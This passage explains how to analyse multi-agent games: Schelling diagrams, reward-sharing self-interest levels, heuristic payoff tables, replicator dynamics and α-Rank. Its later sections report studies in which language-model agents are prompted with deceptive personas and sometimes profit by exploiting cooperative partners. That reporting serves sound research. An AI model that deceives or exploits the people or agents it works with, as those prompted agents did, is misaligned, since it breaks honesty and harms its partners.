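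Selfish agents that can clean might not let this happen. Willis and colleagues trained seven agents purely on their own rewards in a similar environment. In a recorded run, three of them cleaned the river at the start of the episode, left when apples appeared, and came back once the apples stopped growing. Agents like these would count as defectors because their motives are selfish, but their payoff from mutual defection would be much higher than zero.

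Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reprint the two diagrams and observe that even exploited cooperators earn more than agents do when everyone defects. If this holds for a lone cooperator, C(0) is above D(0), so agents have no reason to defect out of fear.

### How much of its reward an agent can keep

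A diagram shows whether defection pays. The limit from the previous section, on how much of its own reward a player can keep if cooperation is to remain worthwhile, measures how far incentives would have to change. For n players, Willis and colleagues imagine a contract signed before the game, under which each agent keeps a share s and divides the rest equally among the other n − 1. If Rᵢ is agent i's reward from the game, its reward after the exchange is

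R′ᵢ = sRᵢ + [(1 − s)/(n − 1)] × (sum of the other agents' rewards)

The self-interest level, s*, is the largest s at which cooperating is the better choice for every agent, whatever the others do. At s = 1/n, every agent gets an equal share of the total, so cooperating is the better choice in any game that meets the stricter welfare condition. The self-interest level of such a game is therefore at least 1/n.

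In the cleaning game, a player who starts to clean usually loses 1 and raises the payoff of each of the four others by 1. After the exchange, its own change in reward is

−s + [(1 − s)/4] × 4 = 1 − 2s

This is positive when s is below 50%. The exception is when exactly one other player cleans, in which case a player gains by cleaning even without a contract. The self-interest level of the game is therefore 50%.

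In a large environment nobody can check every policy, so Willis and colleagues estimated the level by training agents, with five random seeds for each setting. They used three environments from Melting Pot, Google DeepMind's collection of multi-agent tests. Commons Harvest and Clean Up are seven-player games similar to the two above, and Externality Mushrooms has five players.

Willis and colleagues trained agents with a curriculum, starting in each environment with few or no partners and then adding players one at a time. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four kept the apples growing in all five runs, but groups of five to seven ate everything. Willis and colleagues explain that an agent who picks an apple gets all of it, while the whole group shares the loss from slower regrowth. As the group grows, each agent bears a smaller share of the loss it causes.

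They started with these selfish agents, then lowered s in steps and continued training. Their estimate was the largest s at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best total they found.

In Commons Harvest, the average total was 295 at s = 0.33 and 540 at s = 0.29, so the estimated self-interest level is between 0.29 and 0.33. An agent that keeps 29% of its own reward receives about 12% of every other agent's, so an apple picked by another agent is worth about 40% as much to it as one it picks itself. For Clean Up, the estimate is between 0.25 and 0.29. At s = 0.25, another agent's apple is worth half as much as one's own.

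These figures are only weak evidence that cooperation is slightly harder to sustain in Clean Up. The average total in Clean Up was 4,613 at s = 0.25 and 4,173 at s = 0.29, with a p-value of 0.06. Willis and colleagues rejected values of s with a p-value below 0.1. Under the more common threshold of 0.05, the two games would have the same estimate.

The estimates also depend on where training starts. Agents that had previously trained alone, and so had no selfish group habits to unlearn, learned to cooperate even at a slightly higher s than the estimate, though more slowly. The experiment measures how much sharing a particular learning algorithm needs to move away from selfish play, rather than the property of the game's payoffs that the formula defines.

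### A dilemma that was not one

Willis and colleagues drew a Schelling diagram for each of the three environments to check whether it was a social dilemma. They averaged rewards over 225 episodes for every number of cooperators, but used only one trained seed for the cooperators and another for the defectors.

Commons Harvest clearly qualified as a social dilemma. Defectors, who typically ate the last apple in a patch, earned more than cooperators whatever the others did, and the group's total reward rose with every additional cooperator. Clean Up also qualified, although both kinds of agent tended to clean, with cooperators starting at a lower level of pollution. The total reward rose sharply when a second cooperator joined, because one agent cannot clean fast enough to reduce the pollution.

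Externality Mushrooms did not meet the conditions for a social dilemma. Its players can eat red mushrooms, which give a reward of 1 to the eater; green ones, which give 2 divided among all players; blue ones, which give 3 divided among everyone except the eater; or orange ones, which destroy red ones. The group's total reward was highest when one player defected, and agents generally earned more with the cooperative policy than with the defecting one, even though the design seems to pit private gain against the common good.

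Both policies in this diagram came from agents trained only for their own reward, but their curricula differed. The "cooperators" started alone and gained partners gradually, while the "defectors" trained in a full group from the beginning.

A lone player gets a reward of 2 from a green mushroom and 1 from a red one. In a group of five, a player who eats a green mushroom gets only 0.4 immediately. However, eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, and everyone benefits when other players eat the new green ones. Agents that had started alone were already eating green mushrooms when the others arrived, and they learned that doing so was still rewarding. Agents that started in a full group ate almost only red mushrooms and got little reward.

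The diagram shows that agents of the second kind would have gained individually by switching, so they had failed to learn what was good for them. Reward exchange also suggested a learning failure, since sharing rewards did not raise the group's total. An analyst who had seen only these agents could easily have blamed their poor result on a conflict of interests. A different defecting policy, perhaps one that learned to exploit agents who eat green mushrooms, could still reveal a dilemma in the same environment.

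### One language model in both roles

*OpenSocialJax*, published in October 2026, adds hidden rules to Clean Up and Commons Harvest. In OpenCleanup, agents must work out which pairs of tools remove which kinds of waste. In OpenHarvest, they must work out how an apple's colour and ripeness affect its value and regrowth. Groups of five language models play five trials of up to 400 steps under the same hidden rules and carry their notes from one trial to the next.

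For the Schelling diagrams, GPT-6-Luna played all five agents. The prompt told cooperators that they cared about the whole group and would give up some of their own apples to help it. It told defectors that they cared only about their own score. Agents did not know one another's roles, and the environment rewarded each agent individually. Unlike the defectors in the 2018 version of Cleanup, these could clean if they thought it would raise their own score.

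In OpenHarvest, defectors earned more than cooperators no matter how many of the others cooperated, so the game has both greed and fear. OpenCleanup has greed, since a defector with four cooperators earned more than an agent did when all five cooperated. It has no fear, because apples grow only if someone cleans, and a lone cooperator earned more than an agent did when all five defected.

If the averages are accurate, this is enough to locate an equilibrium of the two-role game without the rest of the OpenCleanup diagram. Cooperation gives a higher payoff when nobody else cooperates, and defection gives a higher payoff when everyone else does. The advantage must switch from cooperation to defection somewhere between these extremes, so some group with one to four cooperators is stable. The snowdrift game in *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling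 and Planning* (2024) has the same pattern: an agent should clear the snow if nobody else will and leave it to the others if somebody does.

How different models behaved in a mixed team fits these diagrams, although no model's prompt assigned it a role. In OpenCleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped. The river stayed productive, but Claude earned far less than in a team of its own copies, and the models that cleaned least gained most. In OpenHarvest, the other agents stripped the trees so quickly that leaving apples to regrow became pointless, and Claude stopped doing so.

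The diagrams are based on a small sample. Each environment has more than 57 million possible sets of hidden rules, but each number of cooperators has only three seeds, each with one set of rules and one map. Averaging over all five trials also mixes the effects of incentives and learning, because agents spend much of the first trial of OpenCleanup testing tools. A model that learned the tools faster might get more reward from cleaning, which would change both curves.

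### What two average curves hide

Agents with the same label can earn very different rewards. In an OpenCleanup team of five GPT-6-Luna agents, one agent ate 39 apples in the second trial without entering the river, while another cleared 49 cells of waste and ate nothing. All five had the same prompt, so a Schelling diagram would average their rewards together.

Such differences matter because the average gain from switching may not match any player's gain. In the cleaning game, five cooperators get 6 each, and any of them could get 7 by defecting. Suppose trained cooperators divided the work so that one cleaned all the time and got 0, while the other four got 7.5 each. The average would still be 6. With a defector's payoff of 7, the average gain from defecting would still be 1, but the cleaner would gain 7 and the others would each lose 0.5. Jaques and colleagues found a similar imbalance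 when they trained agents in Cleanup to value the group's reward. In every solution with a total reward above 20, at least one agent's own reward was zero or less.

The diagram also omits who cooperates with whom. Willis and colleagues' 2023 paper contains two three-player games in which a player gets 1 for defecting. In one game, a cooperator gives 1.5 to each of the other two players. In the other, the players sit in a circle and a cooperator gives 3 to the next player. The two games have identical Schelling diagrams:

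| Other players who cooperate (x) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff from cooperating, C(x) | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Average payoff from defecting, D(x) | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |

In the circle, though, a cooperator with one cooperating partner gets 3 if that partner sits before it and 0 otherwise, never 1.5. The best contract differs too. If players must share equally with everyone, they can keep at most 60% of their rewards in either game. If they can choose whom to share with, the limit rises to 75% in the circle, since each player needs to reward only the one player whose choice affects it, but stays at 60% in the other game.

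Like a two-row matrix, a Schelling diagram can show only two kinds of policy. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021) uses Schelling diagrams and also tests whether more cooperation goes with a lower payoff for the individual and a higher one for the group. That test allows for degrees of cooperation, but not for policies that respond to the other players, such as cleaning only while others clean. If that policy is counted as a third kind, alongside unconditional cooperation and defection, five players can form 21 different groups instead of six, and two curves cannot show all their payoffs.

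## Heuristic payoff tables and replicator dynamics

A heuristic payoff table has one row for each way to divide the players among the policies, so five players and three policies give 21 rows. Each row lists how many players use each policy and what each policy earns on average. The IBM group introduced the format in its 2002 paper on pricing and bidding. Its policies were heuristics, or rules of thumb, but the format works equally well for trained agents.

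The table for the two-player example with cooperators, defectors and reciprocators has six rows. A dash means nobody in the group uses the policy.

| Cooperators | Defectors | Reciprocators | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Reciprocator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | – | – |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | – |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | – | 3 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | – | 1 | – |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | – | 1.4 | 0.9 |
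| 0 | 0 | 2 | – | – | 3 |

Six rows replace the nine cells of the earlier table. In general, n interchangeable players with k policies can form

C(n + k − 1, n) = (n + k − 1)! / [n! (k − 1)!]

different groups, while an ordinary table has kⁿ cells. Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, give the example of six players and three policies, which need 28 rows instead of 729 cells. The IBM group's largest games, with twenty agents and three strategies, need 231 rows instead of about 3.5 billion cells. The table still becomes unwieldy when both numbers are large: ten players with ten policies need 92,378 rows.

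### From a table to a changing population

The table gives payoffs in particular groups. To find out which policies would spread, analysts imagine a very large population whose members each use one policy and meet in random groups. Let xᵢ be the share of the population that uses policy i. In a two-player game, the expected payoff of policy i is

fᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ

where Aᵢⱼ is the payoff of policy i against policy j. With n players, the analyst takes every row that contains policy i, multiplies its payoff there by the probability that n − 1 random partners would complete that group, and adds up the results.

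The population's average payoff is f̄ = Σᵢ xᵢfᵢ. The replicator equation gives the rate at which each share changes:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Policies that earn more than the average spread, and the others decline. A computer follows the equation in small steps of size h:

new xᵢ = xᵢ[1 + h(fᵢ − f̄)]

Suppose the population consists of 10% reciprocators and 90% defectors. A reciprocator's expected payoff per round is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.11, and a defector's is 0.1 × 1.4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.04. The population average is 1.047. With h = 1, the reciprocators' share grows from 10% to 10.63% in one step.

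### Reciprocators against defectors

With only these two policies, let y be the share of reciprocators. The expected payoffs are

reciprocator: 3y + 0.9(1 − y) = 0.9 + 2.1y

defector: 1.4y + 1(1 − y) = 1 + 0.4y

The reciprocator earns more when 1.7y exceeds 0.1, so reciprocators spread once their share is above 1/17, or about 5.9%. The threshold is low because a reciprocator earns only 0.1 less than a defector when the opponent is a defector, but 1.6 more when the opponent is a reciprocator. The threshold falls as the game gets longer. With N rounds, it is 1/(2N − 3), which is 1/7 for five rounds and 1/397 for the 200 rounds of Axelrod's tournament.

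A fixed point is a mix at which no share changes, because all the policies in use earn the same. This population has three fixed points: all defectors, all reciprocators, and the mix with 1/17 reciprocators. The first two are stable, meaning the population returns to them after a small disturbance. The third is unstable, since one extra reciprocator or defector would move the population towards one of the other two. The basin of attraction of a stable fixed point is the set of starting mixes that lead to it. The basin of universal defection contains every mix with a share of reciprocators below 1/17, and the basin of universal reciprocation contains every mix with a share above 1/17.

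Evolutionary stability is a related test that needs only the payoffs. Policy A is evolutionarily stable if, for every possible newcomer B, either A earns more against A than B does, or the two earn the same against A and A earns more against B than B does. In the two-policy table, defection and reciprocation are both evolutionarily stable. Wellman and colleagues note that every evolutionarily stable policy is a stable fixed point of the replicator equation.

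The method of computing expected payoffs can change the threshold considerably. The formula in Tuyls and colleagues' paper averages a policy's payoff over all the groups that contain at least one of its users. If half the population reciprocates, half of a reciprocator's partners are reciprocators, but only a third of the pairs with at least one reciprocator have two. The formula therefore underweights meetings between reciprocators, and in this example it puts the threshold at 20% instead of 5.9%. Wellman and colleagues give both this formula and the one based on a player's n − 1 partners, which is correct for any number of players.

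### Adding the unconditional cooperator

Reciprocators increase relative to cooperators as long as any defectors remain, because a defector can exploit a reciprocator only in the first round. But defectors earn 5 per round from each cooperator they meet, so reciprocators need a larger share of the population to survive when there are many cooperators.

Let c be the share of cooperators and r the share of reciprocators. A population that starts with r = (1 + c)/17 stays on that line under the replicator equation, so the line separates the two basins. Above it, the defectors eventually die out, and below it they take over. Without cooperators, the threshold is again 1/17. About 84% of all possible starting mixes are above the line. The table below traces five starts:

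| Start: cooperators, defectors, reciprocators | Peak share of defectors | End |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 39% | 16% cooperators, 84% reciprocators |
| 80%, 5%, 15% | 88% | Almost all reciprocators |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 100% | All defectors |
| 0%, 90%, 10% | 90% | All reciprocators |
| 0%, 95%, 5% | 100% | All defectors |

In the second row, defectors exploit cooperators and grow to 88% of the population, leaving about 1% cooperators and 11% reciprocators. With almost no cooperators left to exploit, the defectors then earn less than the reciprocators and disappear. An analyst who stopped the calculation at the peak would wrongly predict that defectors take over.

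Once the defectors are gone, cooperators and reciprocators both earn 3, so every mix of the two is a fixed point. Reciprocation is no longer evolutionarily stable, because a cooperator earns just as much in every pairing. The replicator equation leaves the mix unchanged, but in a finite population the mix drifts by chance.

This drift matters if defectors reappear. A few defectors can spread when cooperators make up more than 4/9 (44%) of the population. Greed appeared above the same threshold when cooperators and reciprocators shared a row of the payoff matrix. Between 4/9 and 8/9, the defectors multiply and then die out, as in the second row of the table. Above 8/9, they take over permanently.

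García and Traulsen observed this drift in simulations of 20 players. The population had no defectors much of the time, but defectors invaded once unconditional cooperators became common enough. *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* describes the full cycle, in which a finite population with occasional random changes of policy moves from defectors to reciprocators, then to unconditional cooperators, and back to defectors. α-Rank, covered in the next section, also starts from a finite population.

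When players make mistakes, selection rather than drift moves the population from reciprocators to unconditional cooperators. If one of two reciprocators defects by accident, each retaliation provokes another, whereas unconditional cooperators keep cooperating after a mistake. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* finds that unconditional cooperators then easily replace reciprocators, and defectors soon undermine the cooperators.

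### Larger groups and separate roles

The five-player cleaning game shows how the method works with larger groups. A player gains 2 by cleaning if exactly one of the four others cleans, and otherwise loses 1. If a share x of the population cleans, the expected gain from cleaning is

12x(1 − x)³ − 1

This is positive when x is between about 12% and 41%. If fewer than about 12% of the population clean at the start, cleaning dies out. If the starting share is higher than that but below 100%, the share who clean settles at about 41%.

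That result, with 41% cleaners, is close to the equilibrium in which two of five players clean, but players average 3.3 each instead of 4.2. Payoffs are lower because players in a single population cannot agree on who will clean, so random groups often have too few cleaners or too many.

The same problem arises in the game of chicken, whose two pure equilibria each have one cooperator and one defector. A single population settles at half cooperators and half defectors, with an average payoff of 2. Analysts can separate the roles by using two populations, with members of one always playing against members of the other. If the mixes are x and y, and A and B are the payoff matrices of the first and second player, the equations become

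dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ[(Ay)ᵢ − xᵀAy]

dyⱼ/dt = yⱼ[(xᵀB)ⱼ − xᵀBy]

In chicken, the half-and-half mix is then unstable. Whichever population starts with more cooperators ends up all cooperators, and the other all defectors.

*Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) uses two populations to study households that take turns, because two households with identical policies would always run their appliances at the same time. Both households prefer the same time, but each loses 1 to congestion if they both choose it. If one moves to another time, it loses 1.5 to inconvenience and the other loses nothing, so taking turns reduces the average loss to 0.75 each. They can take turns if one starts at the preferred time, the other starts at another time, and each then copies the other's last choice.

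Perera and colleagues ran the equations from 1,000 random starts. When each round counted 51% as much as the one before, most runs ended with both populations always using the preferred time. When each round counted 95% as much, more runs ended in turn-taking.

### Plots of trained agents

With three policies, analysts usually draw the population as a point in a triangle. Each corner is a population with only one policy, and arrows show how the mix changes. Tuyls and colleagues used published match results to draw these plots for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. One triangle compared the full program with two versions that each lacked one component. The full program won 99% of its games against one and 95% against the other, and every arrow led to the full program's corner.

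Another triangle contained two weaker versions of AlphaGo and an older commercial program called Zen. The first version usually beat the second, the second usually beat Zen, and Zen usually beat the first, so the arrows circled around a mixed equilibrium. An Elo rating gives each player a single number for strength, so it cannot represent this cycle. The full version of AlphaGo beat all three programs, so adding it would draw the whole population to its corner.

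Tuyls and colleagues had three trained policies for each of the two unequal seats in Leduc poker, a small card game. They drew a separate triangle for each seat, treating its payoffs as if they came from a one-population game. The second player's triangle had two stable corners, but only one is part of an equilibrium of the actual game. The other would require the first player to use a policy that earned less than one particular alternative against every opposing policy.

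*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) applies the method to language models in social dilemmas. Agents based on Kimi-K2 wrote programs that could read their opponents' code. Cooperative agents were prompted to maximise their payoff without deceiving or exploiting anyone, deceptive agents to use deception where it helped, and a third type simply to maximise their payoff. In a coin game, all trajectories led to a population made up entirely of the third type. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix.

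Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) tested whether messages change these paths in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*. Agents based on the model Gemma-3-12B had a neutral, benevolent or deceptive persona. Each pairing played 15 prisoner's dilemma games of 30 rounds, with a 10% chance that any chosen move would flip. To check how far the arrows depended on chance, the researchers resampled these games to create 2,000 versions of the payoff table. Without messages, the all-neutral population was stable in 86% of the versions and the all-deceptive one in 26%. With messages, the all-benevolent population was stable in 70%, and deceptive agents died out.

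The 70% reflects a small difference in payoffs. In the published table, benevolent agents earn 1.90 per round against each other, while a neutral agent earns 1.84 against a benevolent one. This difference of 0.06 can easily disappear when the analyst resamples only 15 games.

They also tested the personas in a four-player cleaning game. They simulated ten of the 15 rows in a complete heuristic payoff table and did not draw a replicator plot. With messages, a deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 7.13 per round, and its partners earned 1.38 each. To predict whether rare deceivers would spread under the replicator equation, the 7.13 should be compared with what each agent earns in a group of four benevolent agents, rather than with the partners' 1.38, because most benevolent agents never meet a deceiver while deceivers are rare.

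### What the arrows mean

The replicator equation originally described natural selection, in which successful types leave more offspring. For trained agents, the closest equivalent is imitation, in which people see which agents do well and switch to them. *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026), a study of 14 decks in a trading card game, says this model suits a population of roughly similar players who meet mostly at random and can see one another's results. Companies that keep their agents' performance secret would not meet the last condition.

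Replicator dynamics can also describe a single learner choosing among already trained policies. Börgers and Sarin showed this in 1997 for a learning rule that *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) presents. After using a policy and receiving a payoff u between 0 and 1, the learner raises that policy's probability from p to p + hu(1 − p) and multiplies the other probabilities by 1 − hu. The average change in each probability is then hpᵢ(fᵢ − f̄), which becomes the replicator equation as the step size h approaches zero. *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites similar results for simple forms of Q-learning and policy-gradient learning.

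Unlike replicator dynamics, the gradient updates that trained the agents change a network's parameters, and usually turn its policy into one that is not in the table. A defector in Gathering would have to pass through many intermediate policies to become a reciprocator. If these earn little, training may never get there, even if the arrows in the replicator plot point from defector to reciprocator. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) models agents that learn individual actions separately from agents that choose among complete rules of behaviour.

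The size of a basin is therefore not the probability that training will lead to a given outcome. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) reports that, for one learning algorithm in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where players remember one round, changing the learning rate can change the basins without changing the equilibria. In the three-policy example, 84% of starting mixes lead to cooperation under imitation, but the probability of cooperation would be 84% only if every starting mix were equally likely.

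### Cycles and missed equilibria

The dynamics may never settle. In a loop of wins and losses like the one with Zen, exact solutions of the replicator equation circle the mixed equilibrium forever. A step-by-step simulation slowly spirals outwards because each step overshoots the curve, so the final mix depends on when the analyst stops.

A population that stops changing may still not be in equilibrium. If everyone is an unconditional cooperator, no policy's share can change, because the replicator equation never introduces a policy that nobody uses. Yet a single defector would earn more than anyone else. Wellman and colleagues therefore recommend checking the regret of the final mix.

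The equation can also miss equilibria. The mix of 1/17 reciprocators and 16/17 defectors is an equilibrium, but almost every starting mix leads away from it. Starting from many mixes helps to find several stable equilibria, but not unstable ones like this. It also can't reveal the pure equilibria of chicken if the analyst uses only one population. Wellman and colleagues advise having another solution method available for such cases.

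## α-Rank step by step

The outcome under the replicator equation depends on the starting mix, and a triangle can show only three policies. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method that ranks any number of policies regardless of where the population starts. Showing every set of three among seven versions of AlphaGo would take 35 triangles, whereas α-Rank puts all seven in one list and gives the full program the entire score.

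The method gives each player's role its own population of m members. Nearly all the time, everyone in a population uses the same policy, so the state of the whole system is a profile. The process then repeats three steps:

1. One member of one population switches to a different policy. This member is the mutant, and every possible single switch is equally likely.
2. Members of that population copy one another, and better-paid members get copied more often, until the mutant's policy has either died out or taken over.
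3. The next mutant appears, in the same population or another one.

A profile's score is the share of time the system spends there in the long run.

The chance of a takeover depends on Δ, the mutant's payoff minus the payoff of the others in its population, and on the ranking intensity, α. Members of one population never play each other, so Δ depends only on the policies in the other populations, which stay fixed until the mutant takes over or dies out. The ranking intensity sets how strongly payoffs influence copying. A member with payoff f copies one with payoff g with probability 1/(1 + e^(α(f − g))), which is 1/2 when α is zero.

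However many mutants there are, their number is e^(αΔ) times as likely to rise by one as to fall by one. The chance that a single mutant's policy spreads to all m members before it dies out is therefore

ρ(Δ) = (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ)), or 1/m if Δ = 0

With m = 50 and α = 1, a mutant that earns 1 more than the others has a 63% chance of taking over the population. The chance is 2% if it earns the same as the others and 0.07% if it earns 0.1 less.

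The probability of moving from one profile to another is ρ divided by the number of possible single switches. With two players, there are two such switches if each player has two policies and four if each has three. Profiles that differ in more than one player's policy have no direct link, because the model assumes mutants are too rare for two to overlap.

### Defectors against reciprocators

Using only the defector and the reciprocator from the three-policy table gives four profiles. If both populations defect, a reciprocating mutant gets 0.9 instead of 1, so Δ is −0.1. If both reciprocate, a defecting mutant gets 1.4 instead of 3, so Δ is −1.6. When one population defects and the other reciprocates, a mutant in the reciprocating population gains 0.1 by defecting, and a mutant in the defecting population gains 1.6 by reciprocating.

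Takeovers in opposite directions have a simple ratio, ρ(Δ)/ρ(−Δ) = e^((m−1)αΔ). In this small chain the flows along each link balance, so the ratio also gives the relative time in two neighbouring profiles. From a mixed profile, the gain is 1.6 on the way to mutual reciprocation and 0.1 on the way to mutual defection. Hence

(time in mutual reciprocation) / (time in mutual defection) = e^(1.5(m−1)α)

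For m = 50 and α = 0.1, the ratio is about 1,560, and the population spends 99.9% of the time in mutual reciprocation. Both profiles are strict equilibria, but a mutant loses sixteen times as much by deviating from mutual reciprocation as by deviating from mutual defection.

The process can take a very long time to reach its long-run behavior. At α = 1, two defecting populations need about 1,400 mutants on average before a reciprocating mutant takes over. At α = 10, they need about 3 × 10²¹. Mutual reciprocation would still rank first, even though populations that started out defecting would not reach it in any realistic time.

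### Adding the unconditional cooperator

Adding the cooperator gives nine profiles. The gains from every switch fit in a small table, because the gain from a given switch depends only on what the other population uses. The gain from the reverse switch has the opposite sign.

| Other population | Cooperator to defector | Reciprocator to defector | Cooperator to reciprocator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | +2 | +2 | 0 |
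| Defectors | +1 | +0.1 | +0.9 |
| Reciprocators | −1.6 | −1.6 | 0 |

Mutual reciprocation can break down because the two zeros allow cooperators to take over one population by chance. The other population then faces partners that never retaliate, so defectors take it over. The exploited cooperators then do better by defecting. For m = 50 and α = 1, the first three rows below show this path, and the last two show the easiest way back.

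| Profile before | Switch | Payoff | Chance of takeover | Profile after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator, reciprocator | Reciprocator to cooperator | 3 to 3 | 2% | Cooperator, reciprocator |
| Cooperator, reciprocator | Reciprocator to defector | 3 to 5 | 86% | Cooperator, defector |
| Cooperator, defector | Cooperator to defector | 0 to 1 | 63% | Defector, defector |
| Defector, defector | Defector to reciprocator | 1 to 0.9 | 0.07% | Reciprocator, defector |
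| Reciprocator, defector | Defector to reciprocator | 1.4 to 3 | 80% | Reciprocator, reciprocator |

The populations leave mutual reciprocation after 100 mutants on average, and about 68% of these departures reach mutual defection before they return. Leaving mutual defection takes about 2,800 mutants. Solving the chain for several values of α, still with m = 50, gives these shares of time:

| α | Mutual reciprocation, two policies | Mutual defection, two policies | Mutual reciprocation, three policies | Mutual defection, three policies |
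|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 42% | 20% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 31% | 40% |
| 1 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 3% | 96% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

Adding the most generous policy, the cooperator, to the list reverses the ranking. At α = 1, it also lowers the long-run average payoff from 3 per round to about 1.07, even though the cooperator is rarely used.

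The reversal does not need an exact tie. If a cooperator facing reciprocators earned slightly less than a reciprocator would, mutual reciprocation would be a strict equilibrium. Mutual defection would still rank first at large α as long as the cooperator's disadvantage was below 0.1, which is what a mutant loses by leaving mutual defection, because the population would then leave mutual reciprocation more easily than mutual defection.

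This result depends on mutants being rare. In α-Rank, cooperators always finish taking over a population before the first defector appears. Defectors that arrived earlier, while cooperators were still below the 4/9 threshold from the previous section, would tend to disappear. This is one reason replicator dynamics favor cooperation so much more for the same table, with 84% of starting mixes leading to it. The other is that the replicator equation has no mutants or chance drift, so it stops where α-Rank continues.

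### Response graphs and the sweep over α

As α grows, the probability that a takeover succeeds approaches 0 if it is harmful and 1 if it is beneficial, and stays at 1/m for a tie. The ranking then depends on the response graph, which has an arrow from one profile to another if a single player changes policy and earns at least as much as before. A tie therefore gives an arrow in each direction.

A sink component is a set of profiles that no arrow leaves and in which arrows lead from every profile to every other, directly or through intermediate steps. With two policies, the example has two sink components, mutual defection and mutual reciprocation. With three policies, mutual defection is the only one. Mutual reciprocation is still an equilibrium, but arrows lead from it to mutual defection and none lead back.

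Omidshafiei and colleagues note that a sink with a single profile is a pure Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium must also be strict, since any tie would add an arrow leading out of the sink. α-Rank can therefore leave out an equilibrium that is not strict, no matter how high its payoffs are.

A sink can also contain a cycle. The random walk inside a sink component is a Markov–Conley chain, named partly after Charles Conley's theorem on the long-run behaviour of dynamical systems. All improving switches are equally likely, regardless of the size of the improvement, and switches between ties are less likely by a factor of m. In a rock-paper-scissors game with unequal stakes, the Nash equilibrium plays the three moves with probabilities 1/16, 5/8 and 5/16, while α-Rank gives each move a score of one third.

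When a game has several sinks, an infinite α would leave the system stuck in whichever it reached first. At any finite α, every mutant has some chance of taking over, so the system can get from any profile to any other and the long-run shares are unique. Omidshafiei and colleagues regard this uniqueness as a major advantage over Nash equilibrium, since a game can have many equilibria. In chicken, the system would spend half its time in each of the two equilibria with one cooperator and one defector. But the shares are unique only for a given list of policies, and a different list can reverse the ranking.

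The analyst still has to choose α. Omidshafiei and colleagues advise starting from a small value and raising it exponentially until the ranking stops changing, as in the last table. A ranking at an intermediate α can be misleading. In the unequal rock-paper-scissors game, paper leads at intermediate values, although all three moves tie at both ends of the sweep. The right range also depends on the units of the payoffs, because the formula multiplies α by a payoff difference. If the three-policy table contained totals for ten rounds instead of averages per round, α = 1 would give the same ranking that α = 10 gives now.

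Setting α too high causes a numerical problem. At α = 100, the chance that a defector takes over a population of reciprocators facing other reciprocators is about 10⁻³⁴⁰⁵, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. The computation may then fail to determine how much time is spent at each of the two equilibria, even though the exact formula gives a clear answer.

### One population and head-to-head payoffs

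When both players choose from the same policies and have the same payoffs, analysts often use a single-population version of α-Rank. Most of Omidshafiei and colleagues' applications use it, including a ranking of 56 snapshots of the chess program AlphaZero taken during training. The final snapshot ranked first, with the population spending 39% of the time on it. A snapshot from 86% of the way through training ranked fifth, ahead of several later ones.

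This version instead calculates Δ as the mutant's payoff against a resident minus the resident's payoff against the mutant. Rashid, Zhang and Ciosek (2021), in *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain*, give the same comparison for very large α. It depends only on which of the two scores more in a direct match, so the payoffs two residents earn against each other don't affect it.

This is harmless in chess, because one side's win is the other's loss and identical programs split their points evenly. A mutant that beats the residents more than half the time therefore also scores higher against them than they score against each other.

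In a social dilemma, this version leaves the benefit of cooperation out of the calculation. A defector gets 1.4 against a reciprocator, who gets 0.9, so the defector has an advantage of 0.5. Reciprocators earn 3 from each other, but raising that to 3 million would not change the ranking. A reciprocator defects only to copy an earlier defection by its opponent, so it can never outscore that opponent in a match and can spread only by luck under this version.

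With only defectors and reciprocators, m = 50 and α = 0.1, the population is all defectors 92% of the time. The two-population version gave mutual reciprocation 99.9% of the time for the same table and settings.

The result can even fail to be an equilibrium. In chicken, a defector outscores a cooperator, so the head-to-head version ranks defection first. But when both players defect, either would gain by switching alone to cooperation.

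A single-population model can instead calculate a policy's payoff from the current make-up of the population, as the evolutionary game theory library EGTtools does. Reciprocators then benefit from meeting each other. If the copying rule stays the same and each member meets everyone but itself, reciprocators account for 97% of the time instead of 8%.

It is easy to overlook which payoffs α-Rank compares. The *α-Rank* documentation page for OpenSpiel, an open-source library of games, shows code that checks whether a two-player game is symmetric and, if so, ranks its policies with single-population dynamics. The page does not explain which payoffs the program compares. Before trusting a ranking of a dilemma, an analyst can test the program on the defector and the reciprocator. If the defector ranks first at large α, the program is probably comparing head-to-head payoffs.

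### The number of profiles

The chain has one state per profile, and most pairs of states have no direct link. Six players with four policies each have 4,096 profiles, but each profile is one switch away from only 18 others. A computer can exploit this sparseness. Omidshafiei and colleagues call the method tractable because its running time is polynomial in the number of profiles.

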